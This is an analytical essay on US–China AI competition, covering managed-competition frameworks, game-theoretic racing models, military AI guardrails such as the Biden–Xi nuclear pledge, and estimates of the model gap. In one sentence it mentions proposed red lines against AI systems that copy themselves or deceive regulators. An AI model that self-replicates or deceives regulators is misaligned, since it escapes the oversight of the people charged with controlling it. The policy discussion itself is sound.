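Campbell and Sullivan, who had both served in the Obama administration, published *Competition Without Catastrophe* in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019. They argued that American engagement with China had failed because it assumed that Washington could change China's political system. They thought advocates of confrontation were about to repeat the mistake by expecting pressure to make China capitulate or collapse. Campbell and Sullivan wanted Washington to treat competition as a condition to manage, without expecting a final victory like the one over the Soviet Union in 1991.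 Their goal was stable coexistence on terms that favoured American interests and values.

On military affairs, they argued that the United States should accept that it would struggle to restore its old primacy in the western Pacific. It should concentrate on stopping China from coercing its neighbours, and do so with cheaper weapons such as unmanned submarines. They also wanted the two militaries to have hotlines and codes of conduct like those between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. On technology, they recommended tighter restrictions on goods that mattered to national security or human rights, and normal trade in the rest. They warned that careless controls could split the world's technology into rival blocs.

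They rejected a grand bargain like Glaser's as firmly as they rejected containment. They argued that Washington should compete first and then offer to cooperate, and that it should never make concessions elsewhere in return for Chinese help on a shared problem such as climate change. Goldstein, however, thought that linking certain issues, such as Taiwan and Korea, would help with the hardest disputes, although he accepted that keeping environmental cooperation separate had worked well.

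Sullivan and Campbell joined the Biden administration in 2021, Sullivan as national security adviser and Campbell as coordinator for the Indo-Pacific. In September 2022 Sullivan said that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The export controls followed three weeks later. The administration was trying to manage the rivalry and widen the American lead at the same time. Their 2019 essay does not explain how large a lead China could accept.

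### Rudd: rules that both sides accept

Washington could follow most of Campbell and Sullivan's advice on its own, but Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who speaks Chinese, wanted a framework that Washington and Beijing would negotiate. He set it out in his 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay *Short of War* and his 2022 book *The Avoidable War*.

The essay proposed some hard limits to begin with. Neither country would launch cyberattacks on the other's critical infrastructure. Washington would stop high-level visits to Taipei and keep strictly to its "one China" policy, and Beijing would cut back its provocative military exercises around Taiwan. If China stopped building and arming islands in the South China Sea and respected freedom of navigation there, the United States and its allies could reduce their naval operations.

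The book describes managed strategic competition in more general terms, with four components:

- The two governments make their red lines clear to each other and agree on procedures for avoiding an accidental crossing.
- They accept full competition in fields that do not involve killing, including foreign policy, economics, ideology and technology. Rudd's example in technology is semiconductors.
- They define areas, such as climate change, in which they will go on cooperating.
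- A senior official on each side polices the arrangement continuously.

Under Rudd's proposal, neither country would have to give up its ambitions. He expected each to seek every advantage it could within the limits, and hoped the better system would win.

### The four components applied to AI

Rudd's main concern was Taiwan, but each component has a plausible counterpart in AI.

| Component | A version for AI | Washington would have to | Beijing would have to |
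|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | Neither country uses AI to break into the other's nuclear command and early-warning networks | Give up a possible way to disarm China | Give up the same option against the United States |
| Permitted competition | Models, chips, data centres, engineers and foreign customers | Accept that Chinese companies may catch up | Treat export controls as a hostile but legitimate move |
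| Cooperation | Limits on military uses of AI, and warnings about accidents | Share safety information with a country it is restricting | Admit accidents, and let military officers and technical experts take part |
| Daily management | One senior official on each side, with a direct line to the other | Give its official access to facts held by private laboratories | Keep the line open during a quarrel |

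Rudd's proposed red line against cyberattacks covers one of the main routes to a decisive strategic advantage, but it would be hard to police because an intrusion for spying can look the same as preparation for an attack. In 2023 American agencies and Microsoft reported that Chinese hackers had entered infrastructure networks, including some on Guam, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denied it. The red line would have covered any use of that access, but it is less clear that it would have covered the intrusion itself.

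Rudd gives semiconductors as an example of open competition, which would put both American export controls and Chinese restrictions on gallium within the rules. Beijing may disagree when the controls are meant to keep China behind permanently. A government that regards access to compute as essential to its survival will call it a red line, and the framework has no way to settle whether that is right or whether compute is open to competition. Chinese officials also dislike the word "competition" as a description of the relationship.

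Rudd's proposals for cooperation included AI from the start. In his 2021 essay, he suggested working towards an agreement on acceptable military uses of AI, and listed a convention against some forms of robotic warfare as one sign of success by 2030. The two governments have since negotiated only much narrower guardrails.

Events have already tested the fourth component. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues with the United States, and did not agree to restore them until November 2023. Beijing withdrew these channels as a punishment, although Washington regards them as protection for both countries. If an AI accident had occurred during those fifteen months, some of the most useful channels would have been closed.

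### When one side thinks the stakes are total

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and the former congressman Mike Gallagher rejected managed competition in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024). They argued that the United States should win the contest with China, because Beijing was already waging a cold war against it. Their objection is strongest when the two countries are competing for supremacy, because a government that expects the winner to rule the loser will break any rule that keeps it from winning and will assume that its rival would too.

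Rudd answered that the framework does not depend on trust. Each country would keep its deterrent and watch the other with its own intelligence services. If one broke the rules, both would return to an unregulated rivalry that was more dangerous for each. Even a leader who wants supremacy should prefer to win without a war he might lose. Rudd pointed out that Washington and Moscow built a framework for avoiding war after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, even though they saw each other as mortal enemies.

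The racing game described by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrates when this answer works. Suppose the two countries play it every year, and once either races, both race from then on. A country that breaks the rule by racing first gains one point in the first year (4 for racing alone instead of 3 for mutual restraint) and loses one point in every later year (2 instead of 3, because both now race). If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the later losses add up to *d* / (1 − *d*), which exceeds the one-point gain when *d* is above one half. Even a selfish government that cares moderately about the future will therefore keep the rule.

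The result changes if a single breach gives a country a decisive strategic advantage. That country then scores 4 every year, its rival can no longer punish it, and no value of *d* makes restraint the better choice. Most of the breaches Rudd worried about, such as a provocative exercise or a newly armed island, would bring only a temporary gain. His answer holds for AI as long as both governments believe that cheating would also bring only a temporary gain. It fails if either government accepts the dominance doctrine, even if the doctrine is wrong.

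### Coexistence in 2024

In October 2024, the month Amodei published his case for an entente, the Carnegie Endowment published *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a collection of essays that tried to describe a tolerable relationship a decade ahead. Chivvis wrote that Democrats and Republicans agreed on little at the time except being tougher on China.

In Chivvis's scenario, the United States accepts China's continued growth, and in return China accepts near equality in East Asia without trying to replace American dominance with its own. The two countries would have roughly equal economies and roughly equal forces in the region, though China still could not challenge American military power globally. China would keep its claim to Taiwan and its right to use force, but would not step up its efforts to take the island. Chivvis wanted only to keep the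 Taiwan dispute from getting worse, while Glaser and Goldstein had hoped to settle it.

Other contributors put more weight on how each government saw the other. John Culver, a former CIA analyst, thought managed competition under agreed rules was possible if both governments recognised that their existential fears were "at least partially imagined". Stephen Wertheim of Carnegie compared three frameworks for American policy: competitive coexistence, strategic competition and Cold War-style containment. Shared interests favoured competitive coexistence, but he warned that Americans might be more comfortable with containment.

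AI had only a small place in Chivvis's outline, which listed AI norms alongside climate and global health as a subject on which the two governments might cooperate. He also expected that the separation of their technology industries could reach its limits by the 2030s, and that the tension it caused would then ease. That is plausible for most goods, because each country will eventually have cut the links that worry it, but less so for AI chips, because every improvement in American chips reopens the question of what China may buy.

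## 2021–2024: the first guardrails on military AI

Military AI was the first area where Washington and Beijing tried to turn general talk of managing competition into a specific limit on AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from China and Russia. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a sentence to that effect, which was the most specific limit on military AI that the two countries accepted while Biden was president.

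### Four dangers

Automated escalation happens when each side's machines respond to the other's faster than commanders can step in. Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with armed drones, and the software on each drone treats a targeting radar as the start of an attack. One navy's drone switches on its targeting radar to get a better look at a ship, the other navy's drone fires, and the first navy's ships automatically fire back, all without any officer choosing to fight.

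Governments can misread signals even when no weapon acts on its own. Software that sorts satellite images may classify an unusual military exercise as preparation for war. Staff may then pass on the result without checking it because they trust the software too much, a habit known as automation bias. Officials may also mistake a drone's navigation error for a deliberate probe.

A government could give up human control over nuclear use openly, by letting software launch missiles after an attack had killed its leaders. The Soviet Union came close in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders to missile forces once a strike had cut off the leadership, although officers in a bunker still had to act. Humans could also lose control gradually, if a leader with minutes to decide came to rely on a machine's assessment.

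Incidents involving unmanned vehicles have already caused disputes. In December 2016 Chinese sailors seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to ditch it in the sea. When a vehicle steers itself, the other side also has to work out whether anyone meant it to be there.

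| Danger | Possible guardrail | How the other side might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Automated escalation | Machines may shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, but an officer must order any attack on a ship, a crewed aircraft or a target on land | Return fire that comes faster than a person could order it |
| Misread signals | Each military announces large exercises and answers a crisis line at any hour | An unannounced exercise or an unanswered call |
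| Loss of human control over nuclear use | People make the launch decision and carry it out | Probably no sign before a launch |
| Accidents with autonomous vehicles | Vehicles broadcast an identifying signal and keep a set distance, and operators report lost contact | Radar tracks, video or a recovered vehicle |

The rules for vehicles could build on the 1972 naval agreement, and either side could spot a violation with a camera. The nuclear rule guards against the worst outcome, but a breach would be the hardest to detect.

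### Texts with and without China

The Netherlands and South Korea organised a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, held in The Hague in February 2023, produced a Call to Action. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), 57 governments endorsed the call, including the United States and China but not India, Israel or Brazil. It committed them to little more than further discussion. Sterling (2023) reported in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* that human rights experts and academics faulted the call for ignoring the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. China recommended working through the United Nations instead, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

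At the same summit the State Department presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which carried rules the Pentagon had already written for itself into an international text. The February version had twelve measures, one of which required human control over nuclear weapons. The version that governments endorsed in November had ten, and the nuclear measure was gone. The remaining measures, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces, call on governments to:

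- have senior officials oversee systems whose failure would have grave consequences;
- test systems throughout their working lives, within clearly defined uses;
- train the people who use them to resist automation bias;
- be able to disengage or shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The declaration covers software for payroll and promotions as well as weapons, but it adds nothing to any country's legal obligations. Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop it, and the military lawyer Jenks explain its terms in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Many governments wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which the United States opposed. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

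Fifty-four governments had endorsed the declaration by March 2024, when the State Department hosted their first meeting, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China had not endorsed it.

The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, went further than the first. Its Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) names miscalculation and escalation as risks. It also calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, almost the same words that had been dropped from the American declaration. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*, 61 of the 96 countries present signed. China did not, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

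| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Wrote and endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Biden–Xi nuclear sentence, Lima, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

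The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, produced the most practical text of the three, *Pathways to Action* (2026). It asks governments to keep audit trails, report incidents and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It also suggests that they visit each other's facilities where security allows. A few weeks later, only 40 of the 85 countries present had endorsed it, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The paper notes that it was the first REAIM text supported by neither the United States nor China.

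### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. They agreed to restore the military dialogues that Beijing had cancelled in 2022 and to start government talks on the risks of AI. They reached no agreement on nuclear weapons.

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* by Lucero, who studies Chinese technology policy, the Americans wanted to discuss "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems and raised Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese stressed the role of the United Nations and objected to American export controls. Lucero concluded that AI was too broad for one grand bargain and that the two governments should look for several narrow ones.

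China at first refused a narrow commitment to limit nuclear decisions to humans. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) noted at the time of the Seoul summit that the White House had already disclosed this refusal. Two months after Seoul, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed to the principle that only humans should make such decisions.

Unofficial contacts helped make official talks possible. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that around 2020 serious defence officials in each capital suspected the other of putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, or very close to it. Both knew how unreliable AI was then, but still thought the other might do it. Experts outside government kept meeting under American administrations of both parties, while formal talks were "non-existent". They explained to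 one another what the technology could do and how militaries used it, and kept their own governments informed. Diplomats then quietly took up the subject when few people expected success.

Such meetings are called Track 2 dialogues, while official talks are Track 1. Several Track 2 dialogues ran at the same time. Siddiqui and colleagues mention Henry Kissinger's talks with Xi about AI in 2023 and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from both countries proposed red lines against AI systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators.

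Edelman's account explains how the two sides came to share a vocabulary, but not why Beijing changed its position between September and November 2024. Brookings has also run dialogues of this kind with Tsinghua University in Beijing, so it has an interest in people believing that they work. When reporters in Lima asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, why China had changed its position, he said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

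### What the sentence covers

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi agreed on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The second phrase closely follows a position paper on military AI that China submitted to a UN arms control conference in December 2021.

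Each government published its own account of the meeting. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but omits the one on military AI. A second account from the ministry, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes both.

The published accounts record a shared view between the two leaders, with no signed text and no ban on any system. Some later writers describe a stronger commitment. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that the leaders signed an agreement that only a human could launch a nuclear strike, and Patricia Kim of Brookings describes a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems altogether. The commitment was political, and one of the two leaders had two months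 left in office. Sullivan told reporters that he had no assurance from the incoming Trump administration that it would honour the understanding, although Washington and Beijing discussed human control again in their 2026 talks.

The word "decision" limits the Lima sentence to one step in a nuclear launch, the leader's choice. Before that choice, satellites and radars detect something, analysts interpret it, and advisers present options. Afterwards, crews carry out the order. The Seoul text covers all of these steps, because it applies to everything critical to "informing and executing" the decision. The Lima sentence leaves each government free to automate early warning and to use software that helps leaders decide.

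A false alarm in 1983 shows why that matters. A Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles after its satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. If software had done his job and passed the alarm on as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have made the final decision themselves, and so would have complied with the Lima sentence. But they would have had little time to question the alarm, because real missiles could have reached their targets in about half an hour.

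The sentence also leaves out conventional forces, so it doesn't cover the drones in the disputed strait. A war that starts there could become nuclear even if humans made every decision. The sentence doesn't stop either country from using AI to find the other's missile submarines or break into its command networks, which could push a leader to launch early for fear of losing the weapons.

### Why nobody can check it

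Satellites could count missile silos during détente, but they can't photograph software. An inspector would need access to a country's most secret computer systems, and what the inspector learned might help an enemy disable them. Even a thorough inspection would soon be out of date, because engineers can change the software the next day.

An inspector could confirm that an officer sits in front of the screen, but not whether the officer's judgement affects the decision. A command post where staff question the machine's advice could look identical to one where they approve it every time.

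The Political Declaration leaves each government to check its own military AI. It asks governments to make this AI "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks point out that this gives no one outside a country's defence establishment the right to audit it.

Intelligence services might still find evidence, and defectors sometimes reveal what inspections cannot. The wider world learned of Perimeter only after the Cold War. But hacking into a rival's nuclear command network to look for proof could be mistaken for an attack and set off the crisis the pledge is meant to prevent.

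### Is such a floor worth having?

Supporters can point out that the pledge required neither military to give up a weapon or reveal a secret. Sullivan admitted that there was no imminent danger of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and thought it best to start with a simple proposition. He classed the Lima pledge as nuclear risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. Edelman adds that Beijing had long avoided any serious discussion of its nuclear posture, and that worry about AI seemed to have made it slightly more willing to talk.

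The mutual suspicion that Edelman describes can be modeled as a game in which each country either keeps people in charge of nuclear launch or automates it. If both keep people in charge, each scores 4, and if both automate, each scores 2. If only one automates, it scores 3, because it reacts faster but runs a greater risk of accidental war, and the other scores 1. If one government believes the other will keep people in charge with probability *p*, its expected score is 1 + 3*p* for keeping people in charge and 2 + *p* for automating. It therefore does better with people in charge whenever *p* is above one half.

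A public pledge is useful if it raises *p* past that point for a worried government, but it may not raise *p* far. A country that had secretly automated would still prefer its rival to keep people in charge (3 rather than 2), so it would make the same pledge, and a careful rival would know this.

Sceptics reply that states agree only to what they would do anyway. American policy had already required human involvement in nuclear decisions since 2022. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decision itself. That is almost exactly the position agreed in Lima a few weeks later. China has no known plan to let a machine decide either. Political scientists make a similar point about treaties in general, arguing that full compliance may only mean the treaty required very little.

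Votes since then support the sceptics. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. RSIS says they did so because they do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals.

But the sceptical argument does not account for China's earlier refusals. If Chinese officials had considered the pledge empty, they could have accepted it at any time. Their change of position suggests that they saw a disadvantage in discussing nuclear matters with Washington at all, but decided to do so anyway. That is some evidence that the subject is open for negotiation, although it does not show how China's command systems work.

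### What a stronger floor would require

The simplest improvement would be for both governments to adopt the wider Seoul wording, so that people also control the steps before and after the decision. Analysts would then have to examine warning data themselves before an alarm reached the leadership, and crews would have to carry out any launch.

Washington could easily accept the wording, which it has already endorsed in Seoul, but living up to it would be harder. American forces keep missiles ready to launch within minutes so that an enemy cannot destroy them on the ground, and a president who wants to use that option has very little time. Software that combines satellite and radar reports would save some of that time. To keep people in real control of combining those reports, the Pentagon would have to accept slower assessments or give up some of its plans to launch on warning.

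Beijing would have to accept wording it declined in 2024 and discuss a warning system it has said almost nothing about. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after absorbing a nuclear attack, which gave its leaders time to think. The Pentagon reports that China is now building the satellites and radars it would need to launch on warning. If so, the People's Liberation Army will soon face the pressure to automate that American commanders already face, and Beijing could accept a rule more easily before the new system is in place.

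The United States and China could each publish their rules on AI in nuclear command and send officers to joint exercises that simulate a false alarm, without opening their command posts to inspectors. Each side could then see whether the other's officers have a procedure for questioning an AI system's output. That would be weak evidence of what they would do in a crisis, but better evidence than a sentence in a press release.

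Conventional forces would be much harder to include. The Pentagon has planned to field large numbers of drones through its Replicator programme. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings expects a Chinese attack on Taiwan or Okinawa to involve barrages of hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones, too many for human battle managers to handle. Requiring human approval for every shot would leave the defenders helpless, so the rule would have to exempt defence against incoming weapons.

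Attacks on ships and bases raise a different problem, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. A drone that needs permission to fire becomes useless once the link fails, so one that can fire without permission has an advantage whatever the other side has promised. This situation is closer to the racing game, in which each side does better by racing whether or not its rival holds back. Any limit on autonomous attack would therefore need a way to detect cheating. Audit trails of the kind proposed in A Coruña could help after a clash, but only if each military agreed to show its records to the other.

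## 2024–2026: the case for accepting rough parity in AI

The pledge on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima left both countries free to build the most powerful AI they could. Advocates of rough parity want Washington to ask whether the United States has enough AI capability, rather than whether it is ahead of China.

One argument for accepting rough parity is that a decisive lead is out of reach because rivals catch up too quickly. Another is that such a lead is not worth pursuing, because a country can be safe and rich without one. Lonergan and Jensen relied mainly on the second argument. The first became more popular after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as recent American reasoning models. Amodei cited R1 in arguing for export controls. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not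 a Race*, concluded instead that international collaboration had become the rational American response.

### Why a lead might not last

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has worked between the two countries for 35 years, has argued that a lead would be temporary. In January 2025 he and Triolo wrote that chip controls were speeding up China's drive for self-sufficiency, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. They also thought extremists armed with AI were more dangerous than a rival state, because states can be deterred. Graylin's essay *Beyond Rivalry* proposed a cooperative path for the two countries, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Alvin W. Graylin*. In 2026 he wrote about the expectation of a decisive strategic advantage, which drives the race.

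In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that this expectation rests on three doubtful assumptions: that AI development has a finish line, that Washington can hold China back by denying it chips, and that the best model takes the whole market. AI improves continuously in many directions, and competitors copy each advance. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The gap between the two countries' models shrank while Washington tightened its chip controls. In 2025 the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month, and Chinese models released around the 2026 Lunar New Year came within a few percent of American ones at about a tenth of the price.

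The market evidence is a poor guide to military power, since customers choose partly on price and a government seeking dominance could keep its best system to itself. The nuclear comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, because Aschenbrenner and others expect an AI leader to turn a lead of months into control over its rivals, whereas the United States never used its four-year monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb programme.

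Graylin addressed that scenario in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He argued that even a brilliant system would have to run experiments to learn anything new about the world, and that experiments take time. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would quickly produce new weapons, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could quickly improve AI, because those experiments run on computers. Their pace would depend on the number of chips, and the United States has far more chips than China.

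Graylin also doubts that the American military could use a short lead. Certifying a model for classified work can take more than twelve months, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old model. He writes that the advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless Washington was willing to launch an all-out strike with an untested system, and that China's retaliation would be devastating. The certification delay is an obstacle today, but a government that believed it had a brief chance to win permanently could waive the rules. The threat of retaliation matters more, and it depends on China's nuclear forces surviving the strike.

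### Leads in different fields

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, predicts an "asymmetric" AI bipolarity in which neither country wins outright and each leads in different parts of the technology. American companies make the most capable models and control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute, compared with about 10 percent for Chinese companies. China could lead in spreading slightly weaker but cheaper models around the world and in putting AI into robots, factories and vehicles.

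Kahl presents this as the most plausible outcome but does not recommend it. He worries that selling China advanced chips would make it more likely. He wants Washington to prepare for a long competition and to engage China on shared risks.

The China specialist Kyle Chan gave Congress a similar account in April 2026, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). He wrote that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, although some companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about it. Beijing wants efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products, partly because Chinese companies have less money to spend. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

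Graylin treats Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips as proof that China is in a different race, since a country sprinting towards AGI would buy every chip it could get. But Beijing may prefer a slower route that Washington cannot block. Chan compares China's semiconductor programme to the Manhattan Project, which suggests that Beijing does care about advanced AI. He also wants the United States to keep an edge in its best models, so he supports managed competition more than parity.

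Leads in different fields do not necessarily offset each other. Chinese superiority in factory robots would give Beijing bargaining power and a stronger economy, but it would not protect China if the United States used better models to disable China's nuclear forces. Kahl's bipolar world amounts to rough parity only if no single field is decisive.

Sebastian Elbaum and Sebastian Mallaby asked how the United States could live with second place. In a June 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025) reported, they wrote that Washington should keep trying to lead but should also prepare to lose, or for Chinese models to become equally popular. Their proposals would make the loss less damaging:

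- Standard interfaces and an extra layer of software between applications and models would let a company replace one model with another quickly.
- In sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, a weaker but trusted American model would check the answers of a stronger Chinese one and warn the user about doubtful results.
- Washington would regulate which data American companies share with foreign developers without banning all transfers. A hospital could use a much better Chinese diagnostic tool after removing patients' identities from the data.

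The United States could do all of this without an agreement with Beijing and would benefit even if it stayed ahead. But these measures deal with dependence on Chinese products and would not help much against a rival with a decisive military advantage.

Klaassen and McDonald (2026) reject the race for the best model without accepting parity. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, they argue that the West should aim to win the race to deploy AI, because power will go to the country that uses it most widely. They also argue that people will not widely accept AI unless they trust it, and cite a survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States and other Western democracies. They therefore want independent testing and protections for workers.

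### How large the gap is

Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months, without saying how he measured it. Most other estimates are larger. Chan told Congress that Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. In the same month the US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. That is a different comparison, but most leading Chinese models are open.

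| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin, 2026 | Best American and Chinese models, method not given | 2 to 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Open and closed models | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Best American and Chinese models on its own index, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| US testing centre, April 2026 | DeepSeek's newest model and the leading American ones | about 8 months |

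One reason for the spread is that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst has to choose how to date the moment when the leader reached a given level. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if the analyst counts from January, the release date of the last American model it beats. It is two months behind if the analyst counts from July, the release date of the first American model it fails to match. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 105 in April, which gives a lag of five months.

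The measured gap also depends on the test. The research project SPAR (2026) found that it varied nearly fivefold between metrics. SPAR also found that laboratories' own scores were about five percentage points higher than independent ones, but the bias was similar in both countries, so it explains little of the disagreement. A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* noticed that two of the widest gaps in the American government's results came from its own private tests. Chinese developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the government may have picked tests that suited American models, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the private tests.

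The gap also depends on the task. According to Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them*, the American advantage in coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, is large and does not seem to be shrinking. Coding is the skill most relevant to automating AI research, so this gap is more relevant to the dominance doctrine than an average across all tasks.

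Some analysts measure the gap between the two countries in test scores instead of months. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Converting a percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. The percentage gap also tends to shrink as both countries' models approach the maximum score on a test, even if the delay between them stays the same.

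In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot presented its Kimi K3 model, and Axios wrote that the American lead might have collapsed. That comparison is out of date because American companies released stronger models in September. Public rankings also leave out unreleased systems.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A government worried about a decisive advantage needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which can be much longer. If the United States is ten points ahead and gains two points a month, it passed China's present level five months ago. If China gains one point a month, it will need ten months to reach America's present level. This forward-looking gap has to be forecast, and it depends on each country's chips and talent and on how much AI speeds up research. The American lead in compute suggests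 that it may be longer than the backward-looking gap, though nobody can yet measure it.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt

Graylin thinks Washington has misread the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, the type of game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used to present the case for racing. He prefers to model it as a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag together is stable because neither hunter gains by leaving, and hunting hares separately is stable because neither can catch the stag alone. Both do better with the stag, so the problem is trust. Babic and Wong (2026) also compare the competition to a stag hunt in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*.

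Holding back requires very different amounts of trust in the two games. Let *p* be one government's estimate of the probability that the other will hold back. With the scores in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*. Racing is therefore better at every value of *p*, even if the government is certain that its rival will hold back.

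In Graylin's version of the stag hunt, a stag feeds both hunters for a month, a hare feeds one hunter for a week, and a hunter who pursues the stag alone gets nothing. If *p* is the probability that the other hunter also goes for the stag, hunting the stag is worth 4*p* weeks of food on average and hunting hares is worth one week, so a hunter should go for the stag whenever *p* is above one quarter.

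The threshold is low because Graylin gives the stag a much higher payoff than the hare. The racing game also becomes a stag hunt if racing alone scores less than 3, but with a higher threshold. The table keeps the scores for mutual restraint (3) and a mutual race (2) and changes the other two.

| Score for racing alone | Score for holding back alone | Probability of restraint needed before holding back pays |
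|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | No probability is high enough |
| 2 | 0 | Above 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | Above 1/2 |

Lowering the score for racing alone from 4 to 2 reflects Graylin's claim that a lead soon disappears. Raising the score for holding back alone from 0 to 1 reflects the claim that falling behind is tolerable. The choice between the two games therefore depends on the old question of whether a lead would be decisive, and anyone who thinks it would be has no reason to adopt the stag hunt.

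Graylin also uses the stag in two senses. He says the United States is pursuing it alone by seeking superintelligence and permanent dominance, while China collects hares by putting practical AI to work. But the stag in a stag hunt is a prize nobody can win alone, and supporters of a race believe America can achieve superintelligence alone. Later he describes the stag as safe superintelligence that both countries develop together, which fits the game better. For Babic and Wong, the stag is jointly preventing dangerous mistakes, plus the gains from trade.

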